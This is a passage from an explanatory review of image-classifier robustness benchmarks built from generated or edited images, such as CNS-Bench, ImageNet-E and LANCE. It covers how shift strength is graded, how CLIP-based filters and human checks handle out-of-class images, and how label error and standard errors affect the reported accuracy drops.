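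Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models, a newer design that processes image patches as a sequence, are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. This advantage looks less decisive in the accuracies. VMamba, a state-space model, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, are within a point of each other from scale 1 to 2.5, and ConvNeXt's relative error is worse largely because its accuracy starts two points higher. When Dünkel and colleagues corrected for accuracy on the unchanged images, ConvNeXt moved ahead of DeiT3. DeiT3 and ViT have the same basic architecture and differ mainly in how they were trained, yet the gap between them is almost as large as that between the best and worst models in the table, so how a model is trained seems to matter at least as much as its design.

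Similarly, relative error falls from 0.747 for the small DeiT3 to 0.574 for the large one, but the supplement attributes this to the larger models' higher accuracy on unchanged images.

The comparison of training methods uses one architecture throughout. Ordinary training on labelled ImageNet photographs gives 0.926, and adding a larger labelled collection, ImageNet-21k, lowers it to 0.722. Three other models learned first from ImageNet photographs without labels and then trained on the labels. They score 0.732 (MAE), 0.669 (MoCov3) and 0.636 (DINOv1). Dünkel and colleagues conclude that learning without labels helps more than extra labelled data, although MAE scores slightly worse than the ImageNet-21k model. The DINOv1 result is uncertain because the supplement gives 0.676, which would put it behind MoCov3. The supplement also lists DINOv1's accuracy as 84% at both scale 2 and scale 2.5,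 while the other four models lose 6 to 8 points over that step. One of those two accuracy figures is probably a mistake.

CLIP-style models do best by relative error, with 0.228 for one of the larger ones, but the filter that chose the images relies on CLIP. The filter is more likely to discard an image that CLIP no longer matches to its class, so the remaining images probably favour CLIP.

The individual shifts provide the strongest argument for testing at several strengths. For the painting style, ViT loses less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale and more at high scales, so the ranking from a single-strength test would depend on the strength chosen. For the cartoon style, the order is the same at every scale. Dünkel and colleagues also found that ranks change with strength in ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, where a formula sets the strength, so the effect isn't limited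 to generated images.

Failure points also differ between shifts. Failures build up gradually as the scale of the snow shift rises, but most failures under the cartoon style occur around scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that one cause is that "comic book" is an ImageNet category, and a classifier may switch to it once a picture looks enough like a cartoon. If so, some of these failures result from the category list, because "comic book" is a reasonable label for a cartoon of a fox when the classifier can give only one.

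### Does one step on the dial mean the same everywhere?

The scale $s$ multiplies weights and has no fixed relation to how much snow a person would see. When Dünkel and colleagues asked people whether the shift was clearly identifiable, the answer was yes for 24% of images at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. The classifiers' near-perfect steadiness up to scale 1 is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since people could not clearly identify the shift in most of those images. The images' match to the shift's description, as measured by CLIP, improved in only 73% of the half-point steps in scale.

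Research on image editing has since described this problem in detail. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, found that existing sliders have dead zones, where the image barely changes, jumps, where a small step changes a lot, and reversals, where moving forward partly undoes the edit. They require the visible change to grow in proportion to the slider:

$$D(x_0, x_s) = s\,D(x_0, x_1)$$

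where $D$ is a learned measure of how different two images look to people, $x_0$ is the original and $x_1$ the full edit. They train an adapter towards this goal and then re-space its settings to even out what remains. Re-spacing alone can fix dead zones and jumps, but it can't fix reversals.

The usable range also depends on the change. In *FlowSlider* (2026), turning a shiny compass into a rusty one looks plausible up to a strength of about 4 and breaks down badly by 10, while turning a rabbit into a cat is complete at 1. To account for such differences, *FreeSliders* (2025) estimates a separate end point for each concept before spacing the steps evenly. CNS-Bench, by contrast, uses the same six scales for snow, tattoos and sandstorms.

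None of these papers tested CNS-Bench's adapters, so it isn't known how unevenly they change the images as the scale increases. An abrupt failure at scale 1.5 could therefore come from either a sudden change in the images or a weakness in the classifier. For the painting style, DeiT3's failures increase gradually while ConvNeXt's rise sharply at 1.5. Both models saw the same images, so the slider can't explain that difference. It could explain the cartoon result, where failures cluster at the same scale. Plotting visible change against scale next to the failure points would show how much of that clustering the slider explains.

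Even if a slider changed images in perfectly even steps, it would still scale everything the adapter had learned. If the generator's snowy hens also tend to stand in dim light, the light fades as the snow deepens. Gandikota and colleagues guard against such links by naming attributes to hold fixed, such as race when the slider changes age. CNS-Bench's published training target has no term for holding attributes fixed, and it trains one adapter per class to deliberately capture the conditions that accompany a shift for that class. The confounders that Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge can therefore grow with the scale.

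### Other ways to grade a change

Later tests have mostly set the strength in other ways, and "severity" means different things in different tests. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes program settings, as in ImageNet-C, from steps that people would perceive as equal and from physical quantities in a simulation.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a perceptual scale, testing corruptions over the whole range of image quality that people can perceive. They report a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had suggested. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), a test for vision-language models, uses a physical scale. Its light, moderate and heavy fog correspond to light-scattering coefficients of 0.32, 1.2 and 2.0.

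*FogDrive* (2026) uses a driving simulator to render about 660 scenes with the same geometry under different densities of fog. Real photographs can't provide such a set, because light and traffic change along with the fog, and there is usually no clear picture of the same scene. These methods give the strength a definite meaning, but each needs a formula or a 3D model of the scene, and no formula exists for a change such as "plush toy".

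Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, change an image's embedding instead of the image itself. Their method takes two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and moves the embedding from the first towards the second while leaving the rest of the embedding unchanged. It works only for CLIP-style models. These pick the class whose description is closest to the image's embedding, so the point where the answer changes can be calculated geometrically. For one photograph of gyoza, the answer stays "gyoza" until 0.77 of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

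This gives the exact point of failure, with no gaps between tested scales. But it applies to a calculated embedding, and the embedding of a real photograph of triangular gyoza may be different. Yang and colleagues checked the method against generated and real images and report that the answers changed as predicted. The method also can't show whether a person would still call the dumpling a gyoza at 0.77, which is easier to judge from a picture.

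## How is one attribute changed in an existing photograph?

ImageNet-D, ImageNet\* and CNS-Bench all start from a generated picture, so much of the work goes into making that picture resemble the original dataset. An image editor can instead start from one of the dataset's own photographs, so the edited copy is paired with a real image. Suppose a classifier recognizes a plate of pasta on a table but fails when the table in the photograph is replaced with grass. The food, camera angle and light can't explain the failure if the editor left them unchanged.

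Pairs also make the accuracy drop more precise. Suppose a classifier names 160 of 200 photographs correctly and 148 of the 200 edited copies, a drop of 6 points. If the two sets showed different objects, the standard error of this drop (the typical size of its random variation) would be about 4.2 points, and the drop could easily be chance. With pairs, only the photographs whose result changes add much uncertainty. If $b$ photographs go from right to wrong, $c$ go from wrong to right, and there are $n$ in total, the standard error is

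$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 16$ and $c = 4$ this is 2.2 points, about half as much, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the same 6-point drop.

### ImageNet-E: repainting around the object

Li and colleagues made ImageNet-E from ImageNet photographs that already had masks, which mark the pixels belonging to the object. They kept only animals, such as dogs, fish and birds, because animals more often appear in nature without messy backgrounds. Their editor is a diffusion model that takes no text at all. To make a background more complex, it works as follows:

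1. Add noise to the photograph, but only up to step 50, so that the original scene still shapes the result.
2. Remove a little of the noise, and push the picture slightly towards a more complex background.
3. Take the original photograph, add the amount of noise that belongs to this step, and copy the object's pixels from it into the unfinished picture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone.

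The copying in step 3 is a blend of two images:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{o} + (1-M)\odot x^{b}_{t-1}$$

Here $M$ is the mask, 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $x^o$ is the noisy original, and $x^b_{t-1}$ is the newly generated background. Because the blend happens at every noise level, the network's input includes the object while it generates the background, so it can fit the background around the object. ImageNet-9's cut-and-paste method does not adapt the background to the object.

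The push in step 2 needs a measure of complexity that a program can differentiate. Li and colleagues use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The strength of each pattern is its amplitude, and the measure adds up all the amplitudes:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum \left|\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(\hat{x}_0))\right|$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the transform, $\mathcal{A}$ extracts the amplitudes and $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current guess at the clean image. A blank wall scores low and dense foliage scores high. Counting only the fine patterns might seem more natural, but when Li and colleagues tried that, the editor mostly added noise to the background. A number $\lambda$ multiplies the gradient of this measure at each step, so $\lambda = 20$ makes the background more complex and $\lambda = -20$ makes it simpler.

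Because the editor uses no language, words like "studio lighting" can't add blank backdrops and careful poses. But it can only change what a formula can measure, so it can't put a dog on a beach without taking the beach from another photograph.

To change the object's size, position or angle, the program first masks the object and uses an inpainting model to fill the gap with plausible background. Then it resizes, moves or rotates the object and blends it into the background over 25 denoising steps. For size changes, the resulting images had a Fréchet Inception distance from ImageNet of 32.59, compared with 50.64 for plain pasting.

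### What ImageNet-E found

The set has 4,352 photographs in 373 classes, each with 11 edited versions, for a total of 47,872 images. One of the 11 is a control that only adds noise and removes it again, which lowers most models' accuracy by 1 or 2 points. The table shows how many points accuracy drops for the other edits, except two of the four sizes. Every column except the last is for a ResNet-50 trained in a different way. Adversarial training uses images with tiny changes calculated to fool the model, and the stylized version was trained on the repainted images of Stylized-ImageNet.

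| Edit | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | ResNet-50, stylized images | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 92.7% | 82.0% | 91.6% | 96.4% |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| Background chosen to fool a classifier | 29.9 | 37.9 | 33.2 | 16.5 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.3 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 6.0 |
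| Object as large as possible | 2.7 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Object at 5% of the image | 21.3 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 9.5 |
| Object at 5%, random position | 26.5 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 12.4 |
| Random rotation | 25.1 | 32.0 | 27.2 | 13.0 |
| Average of all ten edits | 15.7 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 7.3 |

Li and colleagues' main result is that a more complex background lowers accuracy by an average of 9.23 points across the seven smaller models they tested. Across all 14 models trained on ImageNet labels, the average drop is about 8.5 points.

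Complexity probably explains only part of this loss. The same seven models lose 6.2 points on average when the background becomes simpler, although Li and colleagues expected simple backgrounds to make objects easier to see. So about two thirds of the loss appears whether the background becomes simpler or more complex. The control edit accounts for a little over 1 point. The rest may come from models relying on the original background, or from differences around the edge of the object, where old and new pixels meet. The 3-point gap between complex and simple backgrounds is better evidence of the effect of complexity, though $\lambda = 20$ and $\lambda = -20$ may not change the picture by equal amounts.

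Edges may matter most for thin objects. The ResNet-50's accuracy on the "black widow" class fell by 47 points, and Li and colleagues note that the worst-hit classes tend to have tentacle-like limbs and simple backgrounds. They don't explain why. Thin legs may be harder to see against a busier background, or the mask may have missed parts of the spider's legs and the editor painted over them.

The position edit starts from pictures where the object has already been shrunk to 5% of the image, so its result combines the effects of size and position. The ResNet-50 loses 21.3 points when the object is shrunk and 26.5 when it is also moved, so moving it adds about 5 points to the loss.

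ConvNeXt-B loses less than half as much accuracy as the ResNet-50 on average, and models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs generally lose less. This fits what Vendrow and colleagues found for backgrounds, where gains on the reference images carried over well. The original photographs in ImageNet-E are also easier than usual. The ResNet-50 scores 92.7% on them, compared with 77.5% on the full ImageNet validation set. When Li and colleagues edited all 10,919 validation photographs that have masks, including those of household objects, accuracy fell by an average of 12.22 points for background changes and 22.21 points for size changes.

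The largest drops from background edits come from adversarial guidance, which replaces the complexity measure with the error of a separate classifier. At each step, the editor changes the background to make that classifier more likely to be wrong. Models not used in this process still lose between 16 and 38 points. These drops are closer to a worst case than to the effect of an attribute, because nobody can say in words what changed. After one ordinary background edit, the ResNet-50's prediction for a night snake changed to "spider web", which may be reasonable if the new background looks like a web.

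The results for special training methods are mixed. The adversarially trained model is worse on average, and it starts from a lower accuracy. The model trained on stylized images loses slightly less accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 on complex backgrounds (12.2 points against 13.4) but more on small objects (24.2 against 21.3). Li and colleagues suggest that it relies too much on shape, which is hard to see in a small object. For example, it mistook a small sea urchin for an acorn. The best ResNet-50 in their comparison, with an average drop of 11.8 points, was trained with a modern recipe that used many standard image augmentations and no special defence.

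### Grading backgrounds by meaning

ImageNet-E's backgrounds vary in complexity or come from a random photograph. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, instead vary how well the background suits the object. They remove objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs by human-supervised inpainting and replace them with objects whose classes range from close to the original to far from it.

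They get the distance between two classes from classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights per class, and lists for similar classes point in similar directions. Bersch and colleagues calculate

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the weight lists of two classes, and average this over ten ImageNet classifiers after putting their scales in line. A hen comes out close to other birds, and a holster close to weapons.

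All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested lost accuracy steadily as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairs to the most dissimilar. This comparison is cleaner than one with the original photographs because the images at both ends of the scale contain inserted objects, with whatever damage insertion does. Bersch and colleagues explicitly keep that damage separate. The steady decline depends on how they measure distance. Distances from WordNet's hierarchy or CLIP's text encoder gave differently shaped curves, so the result applies more to classes that look alike to classifiers than to classes that people would call related. For some backgrounds, often human-related scenes, recognition even became easier as the distance grew.

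### LANCE: editing the caption first

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses language to make changes that masks and formulas can't, such as turning a husky into a schnauzer. A captioning model describes the photograph, a language model changes one thing in the caption, and Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match.

For the second step, Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 600 examples of edited captions and then trained LLaMA-7B, a small language model, on them with a LoRA adapter. The trained model can change a caption's subject, object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture (such as painting instead of photo). For example, it can turn a caption about a hockey puck on a wooden table into one about a puck on a marble table. A filter removes edits to words close in meaning to the class name, so that "hockey puck" stays in the caption and the label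 stays correct.

To edit a real photograph, the program needs the noise from which Stable Diffusion would have generated it. It finds this noise by running the denoising steps backwards from the photograph. Stable Diffusion follows a caption by making two noise estimates at each step, one with the caption and one with an empty text, and moving the result away from the second and towards the first. The guidance scale sets how far the result moves. At the default setting, small errors grow, so running the steps forwards again doesn't reliably reproduce the photograph.

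Null-text inversion corrects the drift without touching the caption or the network. It adjusts only the embedding of the empty text, separately for each step $k$:

$$\min_{\varnothing_k} \left\lVert z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat{z}_k, \varnothing_k, c)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ is the point recorded on the way from photograph to noise, $\hat{z}_k$ is the current point in denoising, $c$ is the caption, $\varnothing_k$ is the embedding of the empty text at step $k$, and $S$ is one denoising step. If each step ends near its recorded point, the process ends close to the original photograph.

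The program can then swap in the edited caption, but changing even one word, such as "light snow" to "heavy snow", may redraw the entire picture. A technique called prompt-to-prompt prevents much of this. While the generator redraws the picture from the original caption, the program saves the attention maps, which link words to places in the picture. It then reuses them with the edited caption, so the layout stays the same and mainly the changed word has an effect.

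Reusing the maps for too many steps can block the edit, and reusing them for too few lets the scene change. A new background needs more freedom than a new colour. LANCE therefore tries six settings for each edit and scores the results with CLIP by comparing the direction of change in the captions with the direction of change in the images:

$$\frac{(E_T(c') - E_T(c))\cdot(E_I(x') - E_I(x))}{\lVert E_T(c') - E_T(c)\rVert\,\lVert E_I(x') - E_I(x)\rVert}$$

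$E_T$ and $E_I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, and $c'$ and $x'$ are the edited caption and image. A high value means that the change in the image roughly matches the change in the caption.

The compromise doesn't always work. For *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) generated both images of each pair with prompt-to-prompt and asked annotators which of the two captions fitted each image. The annotators chose correctly for 79% of images made from the original captions and 67% of those made from the edited ones. Le and colleagues suspect that the shared maps sometimes keep the second image too similar to the first.

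### What LANCE found

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on Hard ImageNet, 15 classes for which ImageNet models rely heavily on context. Their simpler baseline replaces a random word in the caption.

| Model | Original photographs | Random word replaced | LANCE edits | Drop with LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 78.81% | 74.01% | 5.85 |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 81.91% | 79.00% | 6.42 |
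| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.79% | 81.18% | 4.24 |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 50.13% | 48.27% | 7.98 |

Reconstructing the photographs without editing them barely changed these accuracies, so reconstruction doesn't explain the drops. For CLIP, however, random edits lowered accuracy almost as much as LANCE's targeted edits.

LANCE also looks for specific weaknesses by grouping similar caption edits and finding the groups that most change the model's confidence in the correct class. The ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" fell when huskies became schnauzers. This could be because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs, but confidence also fell when the huskies became other popular sled dog breeds. The model's confidence in "howler monkey" changed with the colour of the background, and in one example it called a howler monkey a chimpanzee after an edit turned the photograph into a picture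 of a sculpture.

These findings are more like leads than measurements. The 781 edited images cover 15 classes, or about 52 images per class, and splitting each class into five groups leaves about ten per group. With many small groups, some will show large changes by chance, and LANCE picks out the largest. The score also treats rises and falls in confidence the same way, so random changes add to it instead of cancelling out. Prabhu and colleagues followed up one lead, that the ResNet-50 recognizes sunglasses poorly in paintings. They turned photographs from all 15 classes into paintings, and accuracy fell in every class except "baseball player".

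Some edits also change more than they should. When the caption changed from a woman to a lifeguard, the generator also made her more muscular and altered her apparent gender. When an edit made a woman in a miniskirt middle-aged, it also changed her clothes, which is a problem if the label is "miniskirt". These confounding shifts come from the generator's associations with the new words, which also affect pictures it draws from scratch. In Prabhu and colleagues' survey of viewers, background edits scored lowest for showing the requested change, partly because the editor sometimes changed the wrong region.

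### How certain is a 5.85-point drop?

LANCE reports no margin of error for its accuracy drops, but a rough one can be estimated from the number of images. Prabhu and colleagues say that they began with 750 photographs, but the reported accuracy of 85.42% isn't possible with that number, because 640 correct gives 85.33% and 641 gives 85.47%. All the accuracies on original photographs fit 576 images instead; the ResNet-50's 79.86%, for example, is 460 of 576. The accuracies on edited images fit the stated 781, with 578 correct for the ResNet-50. The paper doesn't explain the missing 174 photographs.

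Treating the two sets as independent samples gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7986 \times 0.2014}{576} + \frac{0.7401 \times 0.2599}{781}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points. The usual 95% range for the ResNet-50's drop then runs from about 1.4 to 10.3 points. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and the gap between the ResNet-50's 5.85 points and ConvNeXt's 4.24 is too small to rank the two models. ImageNet-E is much larger, with 4,352 photographs per edit, so its drops have a standard error below 1 point even by this cautious method.

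The two sets aren't independent, though. An edited image shares most of its content with its original, which makes the true standard error smaller, as in the example with 200 photographs. Several edits of one photograph push the other way, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If ten photographs had ten edits each, and every group of ten gave a single result, the hundred images would carry only as much information as ten. With an average of $m$ edits per photograph and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance of the accuracy on edited images grows by a factor of roughly

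$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

LANCE has only about 1.4 edits per photograph, so this factor is modest and the benefit of pairing is probably larger. An exact calculation would require the result for each image.

Accuracy can also appear to drop because some photographs have more edited copies than others. Suppose a classifier gets one photograph right and another wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. If the first has one edited copy, the second has three, and no edit changes the classifier's answer, then it gets only one of the four edited images right, and accuracy appears to have fallen by 25 points. LANCE compares plain averages over the original and edited sets, so this can affect its results. Its filters kept more edits for some classes, such as "swimming cap", than for others, such as "hockey puck", and swimming caps were also among the hardest classes after editing.

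Both problems have a simple solution. Subtracting the average result on a photograph's edits from the result on the original gives one difference per photograph, and the estimate is the mean of these differences. The margin of error comes from drawing photographs at random with replacement many times, keeping each photograph's edits with it, and measuring how much the mean varies.

### Editors that follow instructions

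Newer editors take a photograph and a plain request, such as "remove the backpack", with no mask, caption or inversion. They are convenient, but they sometimes fail to make the requested change or alter other things too. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares three approaches on 200 images from each of several datasets with known shortcuts. The yield is the share of attempts in which an automatic checker accepted the edit, the shortcut changed as intended and the object survived. InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction-following editor, had an average yield of 4.8%. Pasting the original object back afterwards raised this to 28.3%. An older inpainting model that could paint only outside the object's mask reached 38.8%, so masks, which ImageNet-E relies on, are still useful.

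Even with the inpainting model, results varied by attribute. Background swaps succeeded in 48 to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset, but swaps of an accompanying object succeeded in only 18 to 27%. None of the three approaches successfully added or removed watermarks in more than 9% of cases. A test set built this way would be much more informative about backgrounds than about other shortcuts.

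*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a later editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove one object from each photograph. Its filters keep a pair of original and edited photographs only if no more than 20% of the pixels changed and at least half of the changed area lies on the object. They kept 35.5% of 8,000 candidates from one dataset and 41.1% of 6,000 from another. Up to half of the changed area can still lie outside the object, so the filters reduce unintended changes but don't eliminate them.

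Unlike ImageNet-E, this test checks whether a vision-language model's explanation mentions the object whose removal shifted its answer. Removing an object can also change the correct answer, so only removals that are irrelevant to the question change an attribute in the sense used for ImageNet-E. The paper analyses these separately. Its second dataset also repeats photographs, with 2,466 pairs made from 561 photographs, an average of more than four each.

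Other tests use editors for a wider range of changes. *RoboStressBench* (2026) alters lighting, surface materials and clutter in scenes for robots, and annotators check whether the results are physically plausible. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) uses Nano Banana, a general image editor, to edit eye images covering 39 disease categories, and compares a medical model's results before and after changes to image quality and background. *SABRE* (2026) generates the test cases automatically, and each editing prompt states what to change and what to preserve. Its base image is normally generated, but it can also be a photograph.

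An image editor may alter the rest of a photograph even when told to preserve it. As *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) explains, editors based on latent diffusion compress and rebuild the entire image, so pixels outside the edited region change slightly too. Copying the original pixels back into the unedited areas removes this effect, but it can't help when the edit is meant to change the whole scene, such as turning the photograph into a painting or changing the lighting.

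The editor may also make larger unrequested changes. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects with Nano Banana 2 to see which ones matter most to a model's description of a scene. The paper warns that the editor may alter other parts of the picture, perhaps more so when the object is large. To check, the researchers removed the same objects with a second inpainting model of a very different design, producing 1,306 new scenes. The vision-language models still relied more than people did on an object's size and whether it was in the centre, so the choice of editor is unlikely to explain that result.

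## How do we know the image still shows the right object?

Some generated and edited images are out-of-class, meaning they don't show the object named in their label. A classifier that answers sensibly on such an image gets marked wrong, as with the wheat field image that had no backpack.

In the earlier example, a model correctly named 126 of the 200 pictures of cows on beaches, or 63%, against 90% for cows on grass. If the generator left the cow out of 20 beach pictures, the 126 correct answers come from the 180 that do show a cow, so accuracy on those is 70%. In that case the beach lowered accuracy by 20 points, and the pictures without a cow account for the other 7 points of the measured 27-point drop.

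If $e$ is the share of out-of-class images and $a$ is the model's accuracy on the images that do show the object, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-e)\,a$$

Subtracting this from the reference accuracy $a_0$ splits the measured drop into the real drop and the effect of the label errors:

$$a_0 - (1-e)\,a = (a_0 - a) + e\,a$$

The second term is larger for more accurate models, because they have more correct answers to lose. It also limits how long a test set stays useful. With $e = 5\%$, a classifier that classifies 98% of the valid images correctly scores 93.1%, and 5 of the 6.9 points it misses come from label errors.

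The formula assumes that every reference image is valid. If a tenth of the grass pictures also lacked a cow, the model would score 81% on them and the drop would be 18 points, close to the real 20. Equal label error in both sets therefore changes the measured drop only slightly. The formula also assumes that a model never gets credit for an out-of-class image. But a model that uses grass as a shortcut may answer "cow" for an empty meadow, so label errors can inflate the scores of the models that rely most on shortcuts.

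Label error probably increases with the strength of the change, because a stronger change destroys more objects. Dünkel and colleagues measured this for CNS-Bench on pictures of 100 classes with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style. They first dropped every picture whose unchanged version was a poor match for its class. They then accepted a changed picture without a human check if several classifiers and CLIP agreed that it showed its class. Graduate students looked at the remaining 2,700 or so, with two students per picture.

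| Scale of the change | Pictures | Pictures that still clearly showed the class | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,966 | 2,955 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2,966 | 2,906 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 2,966 | 2,740 | 8% |
| 2 | 2,966 | 2,498 | 16% |
| 2.5 | 2,966 | 2,110 | 29% |

If snow and cartoon styles didn't affect a classifier at all, its accuracy on the recognizable pictures might be 90% at every scale. On the unfiltered pictures, its accuracy would still seem to fall from 90% to 64%.

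### Filtering with CLIP

Checking every picture by hand is slow, so test sets usually start with an automatic filter. For ImageNet\*, Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to score each picture against one sentence for the object ("a photo of a plate") and one for the change ("a photo in the grass"). A picture has to reach a threshold on both to pass the filter.

Vendrow and colleagues set the object threshold by scoring all the ImageNet validation photographs of a class against the class sentence and taking the 20th percentile. The filter would therefore reject one in five genuine photographs of plates. They had no comparable reference for the change threshold, so they looked at a few pictures at each of several score levels and picked the lowest level at which all the pictures showed the change.

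With no change requested, 92.6% of the generated pictures passed, more than the 80% of real photographs that would pass, probably because generated objects tend to be typical and easy to see. The share fell to 89.9% for bright sunlight, 80.3% for grass, 62.9% for beaches and 48.3% for rain. It was lowest, at 29.9%, for pictures that had to contain a person as well as the object. These rates don't measure how often the generator lost the object, since a picture of a recognizable hen also fails if the requested rain isn't visible.

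The filter improved the set. Vendrow and colleagues showed crowd workers grids of 48 images and asked them to pick the ones that showed the named object or, in a separate task, the named change. Five workers saw each grid, and they picked filtered images more often than unfiltered ones in both tasks.

### Why a filter can make a test too easy

A CLIP score falls when the object is missing, but also when it is hard to see. A hen half buried in snow matches "a photo of a hen" less well than a hen in sunshine, and other classifiers are also more likely to misclassify it. Removing low-scoring pictures therefore removes some of the valid pictures that are most useful for the test.

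Suppose a set has 200 pictures meant to show a hen in snow. The hen is missing from 20, clearly visible in 120 and half hidden in 60. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the unchanged pictures correctly labels 114 of the clear ones and 30 of the half-hidden ones.

| Pictures used | Correct | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 144 | 72% | 18 points |
| The 180 that show a hen | 144 | 80% | 10 points |
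| 150 left by a filter that also removes half of the half-hidden hens | 129 | 86% | 4 points |

The real drop is 10 points. Skipping the filter nearly doubles it, and filtering too harshly cuts it by more than half.

Dünkel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested a ResNet-50 on their labelled pictures. Its accuracy was much lower on the unfiltered set than on the pictures that people had accepted, and the drop was smaller than it should have been on the set that CLIP had filtered. To reduce this bias, they combined four checks:

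- how well CLIP matches the picture to "a picture of a [class]"
- how well CLIP matches it to "a picture of a [class] in [shift]"
- how similar CLIP's image encoder finds the changed picture and its own unchanged version
- the same comparison with DINOv2, a model that learned from images alone, without captions

The filter removes a picture if at least two of the four checks flag it. The last two checks compare the changed picture with its original, so they can still help when CLIP represents a class poorly and its text scores are unreliable. Dünkel and colleagues also kept models trained on ImageNet out of the filter, because such models would tend to discard the pictures that are hard for ImageNet classifiers.

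| | CLIP alone | Four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class images removed | 90% | 88% |
| Valid images removed by mistake | 36% | 12% |
| Images sorted correctly | 65% | 88% |

The two filters remove almost the same share of out-of-class images, so the advantage of the four checks is almost entirely that they keep more valid images. The percentages for CLIP alone are consistent only if about 4% of the labelled images were out-of-class. Rounding allows anything up to about 8%, and the share in the earlier table is higher, probably because it also counts pictures that only partly show the class. With 40 out-of-class images in every 1,000, CLIP alone would remove 36 of them along with 346 valid images, while the four checks would remove 35 along with 115 valid images. Either way, about 0.6% of the remaining images would be out-of-class, and most of the discarded images would have been valid.

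The 88% figure may be too high for the full benchmark. Dünkel and colleagues seem to have set the filter's thresholds on the same labelled images they used to test it, and those images cover only snow and cartoon style, two of the 14 shifts. The checks could fail in other ways on a ladle made into a sculpture or a tattoo.

CNS-Bench also keeps a picture only if all six of its versions pass. Every scale therefore uses the same pictures, so a change in the mix of pictures can't cause a drop in accuracy. But fewer than half of the starting pictures were kept. In these, CLIP or DINOv2 can still recognize the object even under the heaviest snow, so they are probably easier for classifiers than the discarded ones.

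### Asking people

People can check how many out-of-class images a filter misses. Dünkel and colleagues had two people look at each of 300 images drawn at random from the finished CNS-Bench, and the reviewers judged three (1%) to be out-of-class. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3%, but even 3% would lower a 90% accuracy by only 2.7 points. Out-of-class images are presumably more common at the higher scales, so the effect there may be larger than average. The 1% may also leave out borderline images, such as a ladybug without spots, for which the earlier labelling had a separate answer, "partly class".

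Prabhu and colleagues checked LANCE's edited photographs in a similar way. Fifteen people judged whether the original label was still plausible for each of 50 images, and on average they said yes for 95%. The figure was 99% for edits that changed an adjective and 93% for edits that changed the background or turned the photograph into another kind of picture. An edit can still remove the labeled object, even though a rule protects the class name in the caption. For the class "space bar", one edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar.

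A 5% label error matters for LANCE because its accuracy drops are also small. The table compares each measured drop with the drop that would occur if 5% of the images were out of class and the edits had no other effect.

| Model | Measured drop | Drop from 5% label error alone |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B | 6.42 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 4.24 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 7.98 | 2.8 |

Label error could explain all of ConvNeXt's drop and about two thirds of the drops for ResNet-50 and ViT-B. Only CLIP's drop is clearly larger. This doesn't mean that the models are robust to the edits, because the estimate that 5% of the images are bad is very uncertain. One bad image in a sample of 50 is already 2%. If the true share were 1%, label error would lower ResNet-50's accuracy by less than a point, and if it were 9%, by about 7 points, which is more than the whole measured drop. We also don't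 know how many unedited photographs the same people would have rejected. Asking whether a label is "plausible" is a lenient test, so it could miss some errors.

A larger set of edited images would reduce the random error in the measured drop in accuracy, but not the error from images that no longer show the right object. If 5% of the images are out-of-class, a set of a million has the same 4-point error as a set of 781. It would help more to have people check all 781 images for the right object. Prabhu and colleagues did look through the whole set by hand and removed 8 images, but they were checking for offensive content and stereotypes.

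Zhang and colleagues ran the largest human check, for ImageNet-D. Graduate students first reviewed the images, which had to be valid, of good quality and limited to a single class. The single-class rule matters because a second object can make the label wrong in practice, even when the right object is present. If an image labeled "plunger" also shows a tennis racket, "tennis racket" is a fair answer.

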